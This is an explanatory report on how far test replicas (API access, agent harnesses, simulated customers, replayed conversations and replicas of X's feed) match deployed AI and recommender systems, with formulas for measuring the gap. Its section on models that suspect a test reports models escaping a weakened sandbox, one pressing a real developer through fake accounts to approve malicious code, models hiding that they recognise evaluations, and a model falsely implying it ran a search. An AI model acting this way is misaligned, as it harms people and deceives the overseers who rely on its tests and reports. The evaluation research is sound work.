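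The gap also changed which system scored higher. On a social bias test, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lost to it in the app (90.8% against 93.9%). Across the nine tests, the average correlation between the API ranking and the app ranking was only 0.52, where 1 means the same order. Rankings were least stable when scores were close together. On a difficult knowledge test with widely spread scores, the correlation was 0.96.

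Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app. Adding publicly circulated system instructions made the API's answers vary between runs about as much as the app's. But the average size of the accuracy gap, ignoring its direction, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness of the answers had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the reasoning time mattered in only one of eight trials.

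The gap between API and web scores varies in both size and direction, so testers can't correct an API score by subtracting 3.4 points. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web, while a version of Grok 4.1 scored about 75 through the API and averaged 5.5 on the web. In an earlier round, that version of Grok had scored above 70 on both.

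Ordinary users may experience a different gap, because Wang and colleagues switched off the memory and search features that many people use and tested ChatGPT through accounts with business subscriptions. They also couldn't confirm that the API and the app ran the same model, so part of the gap may come from a difference between models. Companies often update chatbots without announcing it, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, so any measured gap needs to be reported with the date of measurement.

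### How surrounding software changes an agent's score

When an agent works through a long task, the software around the model can matter more than the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tests models in two setups, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The second setup, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

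ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% with the adapted setup in November 2026. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 99.9% with the adapted setup and 62.7% with the standard one. Upgrading the model added about 8 points on the standard setup, while switching to the adapted setup added about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 37 for GPT-6 Astra. The adapted run of GPT-6 Astra also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

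In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an older model. The two settings retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's software.

The setup can also change which company appears to be ahead. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, with a score of 79%. On ARC Prize's main list, it is slightly behind with 97.72%, presumably using an adapter.

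A common setup is useful for comparing models. But to find out what a deployed agent can do, the tester needs the software that the agent runs with. If an outsider's basic setup fails at a dangerous task, that is poor evidence that the company's product would fail too. A company that cites such a failure as proof of safety should have to show that it tried the strongest setup available to its customers.

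### Simulated customers

A well-known test of customer-service agents, τ-bench (tau-bench), imitates both the customers an agent serves and the tools it uses. As *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains, a language model plays a customer with a assigned task, such as changing a flight. The agent talks to this customer, looks up and edits records in an imitation database, and has to follow the company's policies. It passes if the database ends up in exactly the right state and the agent's messages contain the required information. The test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

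In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults to role-play the customers in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. They used the same agent, running on GPT-5.2, throughout.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The most favourable simulator therefore understated the agent's failure rate by more than a third, at 22.2% compared with 36.4% with people.

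Differences in how people and simulators behaved in the transcripts may explain this. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people were polite in 15% of theirs. Simulated customers tended to give their details at the start and seldom blamed the agent when something went wrong, so the agent had less confusion to resolve.

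The error doesn't always favour the agent. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people gave success rates below 63.6%, apparently because they followed the role-play instructions poorly. A better prompt doesn't easily fix the problem either. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

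The criterion for passing is also open to question. People judged the agent to have succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures, and to have failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it marked as passes. Either judgement can be wrong. A customer may be happy with a refund that broke the company's rules, and an automatic check may reject a good alternative solution.

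The 63.6% comes from participants who were paid to pretend and had no money or holiday at stake, so it is not the agent's success rate with real customers either. It is still a better benchmark than results from another language model. Zhou and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise: test widely with simulators, have people repeat a smaller selection of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the conclusions still hold.

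### Imitation tools and physical devices

An imitation tool can be an ordinary program, such as τ-bench's database, or a language model that generates the responses the real tool would have returned. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried the second approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 120,000 records of employees working with its coding agent. Another model was given pairs of records, one real and one with imitation tool responses, and had to pick the real one. With a basic imitation, it picked the wrong record 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitation could draw on resources that few outsiders could supply (the original record, the matching version of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access).

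Realistic responses don't guarantee a correct verdict, especially for agents that control physical objects. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, checked a smart-home simulator against a real home. They sent commands to real lights, and used a camera that had first shown it could distinguish on from off in that room. The main measure was the risk of false clearance:

false clearance risk = runs that passed in simulation but failed in the home ÷ runs that passed in simulation

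The simulator passed all 240 light trials. Whether it was wrong depended on the definition of success.

| Definition of success | Passed runs that failed in the real home |
|---|---|
| The change is in place when the command is reported complete | 240 of 240 |
| The camera sees the change at the moment of the check | 42 of 240 |
| The home's software reports the change at the moment of the check | 20 of 240 |
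| The change is in place once the light has settled | 0 of 240 |

All 42 of the camera's failures came from checks made within a quarter of a second of switching lights off. The 17.5% failure rate therefore depends heavily on how many quick checks the researchers included, and is not a rate for ordinary use. A brief delay rarely matters with a lamp, but it could matter if an agent turned off a heater and immediately acted as if the power were off.

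Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict which passes would fail. They grouped earlier trials by the definition of success, the type of device chain, and features such as whether the light was going on or off. For each group they calculated:

estimated risk = (failures + ½) ÷ (passed runs + 1)

Ten passes with no failures give an estimated risk of failure of about 4.5%, not zero. The researchers finalized these estimates before testing a chain they had not physically measured, in which a door sensor controls a lamp. The passes came from the home's real software running with virtual devices, not from the simulator, so this part of the study doesn't test the simulator's own verdicts.

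The camera recorded 38 failures in 132 trials. In all 11 sessions, the method's predictions were more accurate than those of a baseline that did not use the definition of success. But a simple table of each device's past delays did better than the method in seven of the last eight sessions, when the researchers controlled the room's light with curtains. In the first three sessions, under natural light, the method was slightly ahead of the table, but the difference could have been due to chance. Six of the last eight sessions produced identical results, so the 11 wins over the baseline are weaker evidence than 11 independent wins would be. All the predictions concern one home.

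A second simulator agreed with the first on every case both could judge, and it missed the same physical failures. Two replicas may therefore agree only because they share a mistake. Trials with different equipment at two other sites found no failures in the devices' reported or final states, because the software there waited for a device to confirm each change. A regulator couldn't apply the first home's failure rate to those buildings.

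The surrounding software mattered here too. A small language model performed the planned actions in every simulated trial when it was run by one widely available agent program, but in only 52% to 88% of trials when it was run by two programs the researchers had written.

### Models that suspect a test

A language model may detect that its environment is simulated and behave differently as a result. Researchers use the model's written reasoning or measurements of its internal activity to infer whether it has detected the simulation.

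In November 2026 Anthropic reported on tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. It was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

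Considering a possibility is not the same as acting on it, so the 96% doesn't show that the 3.1% is wrong. The two figures also come from different tests. But a simple equation shows why frequent suspicion makes a low rate of misbehaviour hard to interpret:

observed rate = (share of runs with suspicion × rate in those runs) + (share without suspicion × rate in those runs)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test runs and suspects a test in 90% of them. If it misbehaves in 1% of the runs where it suspects a test, the rate in the others must be 21%. If it misbehaves in 3.2% of the runs where it suspects a test, the rate in the others is only 1.2%. The overall rate is 3% in both cases, but in the first the model could be far more dangerous to real users, who seldom give it reason to suspect a test.

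Suspicion could distort the results in either direction. A model might follow the rules because its reasoning treats the situation as a test, or break them because it treats the victims as fictional. The available evidence mainly supports the first possibility. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. If this holds for newer models, good test results probably make them look safer than they are.

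A test in which a model misbehaves can still prove that the misbehaviour is possible. In a UK AI Security Institute exercise, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. The developer was a real person, however the model interpreted the situation in its reasoning. But nine in 43 does not estimate how often Anthropic's customers would see such behaviour, because the testers had switched off the safeguards that the company applies to its general-release models.

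Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The cause could be improved training or greater awareness of being tested. Either would produce the same low score, so repeating the test can't resolve their disagreement.

A better test would vary how strongly the model suspects it is being tested while keeping the task the same. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the effect of this awareness on behaviour for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did report that, in 43% of its audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The figure doesn't show whether awareness made those choices safer or more harmful, or by how much.

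A model can recognise a test without saying so, so counting how often it mentions being tested can underestimate its awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK government results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) therefore wants outside evaluators to be able to examine and adjust a model's internal activity. Without that access, a tester can run an obviously artificial version of a scenario alongside a more realistic one and report the difference in behaviour. If the model misbehaves more in the realistic version, even that rate may underestimate how often it would misbehave in real use.

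### Tests built from real conversations

Another remedy is to start with situations that real users created. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, with identifying details removed. They kept each conversation up to one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next reply, and used a third model to label any misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they applied the same labels to its real conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

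The replays looked much more like real use than ordinary tests did. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of test awareness, the rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real use. Replays therefore greatly reduce the problem of models suspecting a test, at least for GPT-5.2.

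The forecasts of misbehaviour were less consistent. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model. Replays are therefore most useful when a new model behaves very differently from the old one, though nobody knows in advance whether it will.

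The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the replay software and the live product, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the product's environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even a company that has the model and the records can get a rate badly wrong if the surrounding software differs.

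Outsiders don't have the company's records, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to publish in 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. In 63.9% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often, when guessing would give 50%. An academic or charity could use such estimates to decide which kinds of misbehaviour to investigate first, but they are too imprecise to establish a misbehaviour rate on which to base a fine. They may also be less accurate for other companies' models, because WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations.

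The study's replays also excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Each replay produced only one new reply, so it couldn't show how problems might develop gradually as a user and a model respond to each other.

Rare but disastrous failures are the hardest to find by replaying conversations. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Testers still have to construct scenarios for such failures, and a model may recognise these unusual scenarios as tests.

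## Measuring the distance between replica and real system

Williams and colleagues could measure how far off their replays were because OpenAI later had real conversations to compare them with. Outsiders seldom have such complete data, so they have to judge a replica by several partial checks. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, because an early failure can make the later ones pointless. Each check should be as strict as the credibility goals set for the decision require.

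| Check | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| 1. List the replaced parts | If the claim depends on a part that is missing, the builder has to add it or narrow the claim |
| 2. Measure the noise floor | The effect could be chance, and the study needs more accounts or more runs |
| 3. Compare inputs and behaviour with real distributions | The replica may show that something can happen, but not how often |
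| 4. Run a known-answer test | Nobody should rely on the replica for similar questions until the builder has explained the error |
| 5. Vary the arbitrary settings | The result depends on a guess, and the builder should report the whole range |
| 6. Predict a held-back change | The replica may describe the present system, but it can't support a forecast |
| 7. Date the result and set when to repeat it | The result may describe a system that no longer exists |

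### Replaced parts and the noise floor

For each of the five parts of the deployed system, the list should record whether the replica uses the real thing, a copy or an imitation, and whether the claim depends on that part. The list should cover only parts that run. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to parameters in X's published code that looked like gaps but belonged to old code that the 2025 feed no longer runs. An assessor who counted them would criticise a replica for omissions that can't affect anyone's feed.

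To measure the noise floor, the researcher runs pairs of identical replicas at the same time and records how much they differ. Kaplan and colleagues made suitable accounts by cloning them from the same initial run. If *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between identical accounts, then chance alone will usually keep the average difference across *n* pairs below:

noise floor ≈ 1.96 × *s* ÷ √*n*

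Suppose the difference in the share of harmful videos between two identical accounts has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The noise floor is then about 8 points for a single pair and 2 points for the average of 16 pairs. Chance could therefore explain a 5-point gap between teenage and adult accounts in one pair, but would be unlikely to explain an average gap of that size across 16. The calculation requires independent pairs and enough identical pairs to estimate this standard deviation well. Mosnar and colleagues' control pairs varied so much that a single pair could have been badly misleading.

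Users in a simulated population influence one another, so a run with 500 users gives only one observation of a collective result. To get more observations, the researcher has to repeat the whole run. Consistent results across runs still do not show that the simulation is realistic.

### Comparing inputs and behaviour with real users

The next step is to compare what the replica receives and does with donated records. For behaviour that falls into categories, a common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). If P is the real share in each category and Q is the replica's share, then:

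M = (P + Q) ÷ 2

JSD = ½ × sum of P × log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ × sum of Q × log₂(Q ÷ M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose real teenagers finish 20% of videos, watch part of 50% and skip 30%, while a synthetic account finishes 60%, watches part of 20% and skips 20%. The JSD is about 0.13. That number is hard to interpret alone, so for comparison the assessor should also split the real users at random into two halves and calculate the JSD between them. Papers can use different logarithm bases, and some report the square root of the JSD, so the assessor should check which version each paper uses before comparing their figures.

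JSD ignores how far apart the categories are. If real users all watched for 5 seconds, a replica that always watched for 6 seconds would have a JSD of 1, and so would one that always watched for 60. For quantities such as watch time, the earth mover's distance is more informative. With equal numbers of real and simulated observations, sorted from shortest to longest, it is:

earth mover's distance = average of |real value − replica value| at the same position in the two lists

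The two replicas would then score 1 second and 55 seconds. Both measures mainly serve prevalence claims.

A matching average is not enough to show that a replica behaves like the real system. In *PsyBer-Agent*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 500 people and 500 language-model users browse the same interface with the same recommender. The click rates were 30.0% for people and 29.6% for the simulated users. But when the simulator was compared with recorded behaviour, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was about 0.21 for magazine subscriptions and 0.32 to 0.65 for films, depending on the recommender. In a replay of film records, only 27.5% of the simulator's decisions were correct, though four rival simulators did worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the close click rates don't show whether the simulator could predict which of several recommenders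 would win a live test.

The measured distance also depends on how an assessor compares behaviour. *UserArena* (2026), a benchmark for simulated shoppers, uses both replays and free runs. In a replay, the simulator receives the recorded state at each step of a real session and predicts the next action. In a free run, it continues from its own choices, so an early mistake changes what it sees later. A synthetic account on a live feed is always in a free run. The benchmark also compares real and simulated shoppers within groups, such as frequent and occasional users, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall average.

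The comparison should include the decision that matters. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) checked simulators against real purchases and found that the distortion was concentrated among people who didn't buy. A simulator can imitate how customers talk and still be wrong about whether they buy. The equivalent on a video feed is a teenager who gets bored and closes the app.

In *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that when one person and one simulated user behave differently, the cause may be an ambiguous persona, incomplete instructions, the person's own interpretation of the role, or chance, rather than the simulator. They use single comparisons to diagnose problems, not for statistical validation.

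### Measures for order, size and predicted failures

Some claims depend only on order, such as which of four ranking rules shows teenagers the least harmful content. Rank correlation suits these claims, as well as simple contrasts between groups. One version, Kendall's τ, compares every possible pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Four rules make six pairs. If the replica orders five correctly and one incorrectly, τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. Perfect agreement gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1.

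Forecasts and claims about magnitude need the error in effect size:

error in effect size = effect in the replica − effect in the deployed system

Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, give an example that shows why it is not enough for a simulator to rank systems correctly. Two chatbots succeed with real users 10% and 20% of the time. One simulator estimates these rates at 5% and 80%, and another at 15% and 25%. Both rank the chatbots correctly, but the first puts the difference between them at 75 points when it is really 10, an error in effect size of 65 points. The second gets the difference right, even though each of its estimates is 5 points too high. Bernard and Balog suggest setting a tolerance for the error according to the use. A regulator should set that tolerance before seeing the results.

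For predictions that particular cases will fail, such as an agent's test passes that won't hold in a real home, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability of failure − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so lower scores are better. A prediction of 90% scores 0.01 if the case fails and 0.81 if it doesn't. Low scores are easy to get when failures are rare. If 10% of cases fail, a forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09, so a replica that scores 0.08 on those cases predicts only slightly better than the base rate.

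A replica can match the real system's failure rate but fail for different reasons. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which draws on 483 conversations between people and airline or retail agents, also compares whether the agent, the customer or the environment was responsible when both the person's and the simulated customer's conversations failed. Suppose an agent fails 30% of people because it misreads the refund policy, and 30% of simulated customers because they give the wrong booking number. The rates match, but fixing the problem found in the simulation would not help the company's real customers.

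### Why a simulator can train a good recommender and misrepresent users

Companies also use simulated users to train recommenders, but success at this doesn't show that the simulated users are realistic, because a recommender can learn the right order of videos from users whose behaviour is badly wrong in other ways. Suppose real people finish 20% of cooking videos and 10% of news videos, and simulated people finish 80% and 40%. The recommender would still correctly learn to put cooking first, but a regulator who used the same simulator to estimate how often people finish videos would get a figure that is too high by a factor of four.

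Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Information Seeking*, separate a simulator's usefulness from its validity. They warn that a simulator may improve a recommender's ranking score and still have too little variety between users or leak the right answers. For example, a simulated user with access to the film the real person later chose could click on it. The recommender would then score well on a test that rewards finding that film, although nobody had learned how people choose. Lin and colleagues want validity checks to compare simulations with real logs, measure variety across personas and test for such leaks.

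Making a simulator behave like users can conflict with making it predict a system's performance accurately. Using five sets of recorded conversations, Bernard and Balog ranked simulators by how closely they matched the users' behaviour and by how accurately they predicted the chatbot's success rate. The two rankings were negatively correlated in six of ten comparisons. In one case, the simulator that behaved least like the recorded users on both measures of behaviour predicted the success rate exactly. The success labels came from a formula that Bernard and Balog wrote, not from real users, so the experiment shows that the two goals can conflict but not how often they do in practice.

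### What real users saw on X

X is a good platform for known-answer tests because two outside teams have studied its ranked feed with real users. Users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could compare the two without the company's help.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 US users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, usually shown in a mixed order. Because each person served as their own control, differences in whom people followed could not explain the results.

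The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and reported standardised effects:

effect = (average in the ranked feed − average in the chronological feed) ÷ standard deviation in the chronological feed

Ranking increased anger in tweets by 0.47 standard deviations, and partisanship and hostility towards the other political side by 0.24 each. Among political tweets, anger rose by 0.75. Reading the ranked tweets made people feel slightly worse about the other side (−0.17). They liked the ranked tweets a little more overall (0.06), but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (−0.18). Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranked feed, whereas the team had hypothesized that only happiness would rise and the other three would fall.

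Milli and colleagues also sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the opposing political side. A platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets, so the result is weak evidence about what such a ranking would do at full scale.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%). The study also covered only one point in time. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts they discover through the ranked feed, so over time the algorithm influences the chronological feed that the study used as its baseline.

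*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) measured this influence in an experiment. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid active US users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. About three-quarters had used the ranked feed beforehand, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm off and switching it on.

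Switching the algorithm on changed some political opinions. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had started on the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties didn't change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions.

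Several hundred participants also ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

The researchers attribute the one-way effect to the ranked feed leading people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed than in the chronological feeds of people who hadn't. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Most participants reported their own compliance, and the effects on opinion seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

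The lasting effect is hard for a replica to reproduce. A simulation that starts every run with a fresh account and a fixed list of follows may reproduce the posts that the algorithm promotes, but it can't reproduce a change that remains after the algorithm is removed. A regulator who relied on such a simulation would probably overestimate the effect of a compulsory chronological feed.

### Where replicas of X agree with real users

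The known answers cover both what the feed shows and how people respond to it. Synthetic accounts have no opinions to change, so they can be tested only against the results about the feed. There, the results from replicas and from real users agree fairly well on the direction of X's political tilt.

| Study | Users and date | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Real US users, summer 2023 | The same users' chronological feeds | Conservative posts 20% more common, liberal posts 3% |
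| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Simulated French users, March 2023 | Simulated chronological feed | Overall advantage for the right, smaller than in Twitter's own experiment |
| Morosini and colleagues | Language-model accounts, November 2024 | The same accounts' Following feeds | Right-leaning posts 23% more common, no significant rise for left-leaning posts |

The language-model accounts come close to the real users, with effect sizes about 3 points apart. That gap is only a rough measure of the replica's error, because the two studies did not measure quite the same thing. They labelled posts using different methods, and the language model's likes affected what its accounts received. The accounts also ran more than a year later, during a presidential election and after Elon Musk had endorsed Trump. If X's tilt had grown in the meantime, a replica that matched the 2023 figure would have underestimated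 the 2024 one.

A second comparison is looser. Milli and colleagues found more anger in the ranked feed, and Morosini and colleagues found more toxic posts. Anger and toxicity are different measures, so only the direction of the results is comparable.

Another audit appears to conflict with the experiment on real users, but the two studies made different comparisons. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 synthetic accounts on X from 2 October to 19 November 2024, in left-leaning, right-leaning, balanced and neutral groups of 30. Looking only at posts from accounts that the synthetic accounts didn't follow, they found that left-leaning accounts received less from the opposing side than balanced ones did. Gauthier and colleagues compared each person's ranked feed with the same person's chronological feed, and found that ranking increased the conservative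 share of the political posts shown to Democrats from 5.4% to 9.3%. The algorithm could show a left-leaning user more conservative posts than a chronological feed would, but fewer than a centrist sees.

The populations differed too. The 120 accounts never liked or replied to anything, and they followed only news outlets and political figures, or nobody at all. Those that followed nobody received a right-leaning selection by default. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) warns that findings from synthetic accounts may not hold for real users. Neither study of real users can test whether this one does, because Milli and colleagues required participants to follow at least 50 accounts, and Gauthier and colleagues recruited people who were already active.

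A replica can also reproduce the tilt for the wrong reason. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Milli and colleagues' data on 188 left-leaning participants and 188 similar right-leaning ones. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked feed, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it. Musk's account appeared in 94 of the 376 participants' chronological feeds and 179 of their ranked ones. The analysis is correlational, but a replica built with an explicit preference for right-leaning accounts could match the overall tilt and still wrongly predict what would happen if Musk stopped posting.

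All the real-user data come from 2023. By 2025, according to Bekavac and Mayer, X had added Grok to moderation, labelling and ranking, and it has since rewritten the system. Comparing a replica of today's feed with the 2023 results is therefore inconclusive, because a mismatch may reflect changes at X and a match may be a coincidence. A fairer test is to rebuild the 2023 feed from 2023 code and posts. Success would support the method, but validating a replica of the current system would still require newer data.

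### Arbitrary settings, held-back changes and expiry dates

Every replica has settings that the builder had to guess. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara gave posts near the top of a feed more weight because people are more likely to see them. They assumed that the top 20% of a feed receives 70% of the attention, a figure they adapted from research on how views are spread across an account's videos on TikTok and YouTube. In a feed of 500 posts, the hundredth post then counts about 30% as much as the first. But in the sessions that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti recorded, the median user read only 30 tweets. An assessor should repeat the analysis with weights that fall much faster down the feed and check whether the conclusion still holds.

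Milli and colleagues made two checks of this kind. Their results held when they used anywhere from the first five to the first ten tweets, and were similar when GPT-4 judged the tweets instead of the participants. For users simulated with a language model, Ma and colleagues add the prompt, the choice of model and the settings that control its randomness to the list of things to vary. The builder should decide the range of each setting before running the tests, because afterwards it is too easy to drop an inconvenient value as unrealistic.

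Predicting a held-back change is harder than reproducing a known result, because the replica has to respond correctly to something new. The builder writes down a forecast before seeing the outcome and compares it with the simplest alternative, which is that nothing will change:

skill = 1 − |forecast − outcome| ÷ |value before the change − outcome|

Suppose harmful videos make up 12% of a feed before a redesign and 8% afterwards. If the replica's forecast was 9%, it is off by 1 point, while assuming no change is off by 4, so the forecast's skill is 0.75. A forecast of 13% has a skill of −0.25, so the regulator would have done better assuming no change. The formula doesn't work if the value stays the same, so the assessor should then report just the error.

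To test whether a replica of X captures the one-way effect, a builder could fit it to the people who started on the ranked feed and then use it to predict what happened to those who switched to that feed. A simulation that uses a recent language model might pass because the model's training data included the published study, so predicting the effect of a future change, such as X's next adjustment of its ranking weights, would be a better test.

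Finally, the report should give the dates of the data and the versions of the app, code and models. Ma and colleagues recommend logging the inputs, actions, times, model identifiers and provider settings of each run. A sensible expiry rule combines a fixed date with events that trigger an earlier repeat, such as the release of a new ranking model. A researcher can watch for unannounced changes by running a few accounts with the same script each month. If the results change by more than the noise floor, the researcher should repeat the full study.

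### Correcting a large simulation with a small real sample

When some real users donate their data, researchers can use it to correct the simulation's results as well as test them, through a method called prediction-powered inference. They build a replica of each donor in the same way as the other simulated users and measure the difference between each replica's result and the donor's. They then use the average difference to correct the result of the full simulation.

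In an invented example, 10,000 simulated feeds contain 12% harmful videos on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between feeds. Separately, 400 real users donate their records. Their real exposure to harmful videos is on average 4.5 percentage points lower than that of their replicas, and the standard deviation of this difference is 20 percentage points.

corrected estimate = simulated average + average of (real − simulated) among donors = 12% − 4.5 points = 7.5%

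Both averages are uncertain, so the standard error combines the two:

standard error = √(0.15² ÷ 10,000 + 0.20² ÷ 400) ≈ 0.0101, or about 1 percentage point

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 5.5% to 9.5%. The simulation alone would give 12% plus or minus 0.3 points, a far more precise range that doesn't include the corrected figure. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of donors. Raising the number of simulated feeds to a million would leave the interval nearly unchanged, but 1,600 donors would narrow it to about plus or minus 1 point.

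The simulation may still not be worth running. If the donors' real exposure has a standard deviation of 0.15, their records alone give an interval of plus or minus 1.5 points, which is narrower than the corrected one. The corrected interval is wider because the replicas' errors in this example vary greatly from person to person, which adds noise. If every replica were too high by nearly the same amount, so that the differences had a standard deviation of only 0.05, the corrected interval would be about plus or minus 0.6 points. The method can remove a consistent error of any size with little added noise, but it gains little from replicas that don't reflect the differences between people.

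A refinement guards against this by giving the simulation a weight, *w*:

estimate = donors' real average + *w* × (average of all simulated feeds − average of the donors' replicas)

Setting *w* to 1 gives the correction above, and setting it to 0 leaves the simulation out. The researcher chooses the weight that gives the narrowest interval, and that weight will be close to zero if the replicas track their donors badly.

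The interval is valid only under several assumptions. The donors must be independent of one another and representative of the users in question, and so must the people whom the 10,000 feeds simulate. The records must cover the same period and use the same definition of harm. The builder must not have used a donor's recorded exposure to tune that donor's replica, because that replica would then look more accurate than the others.

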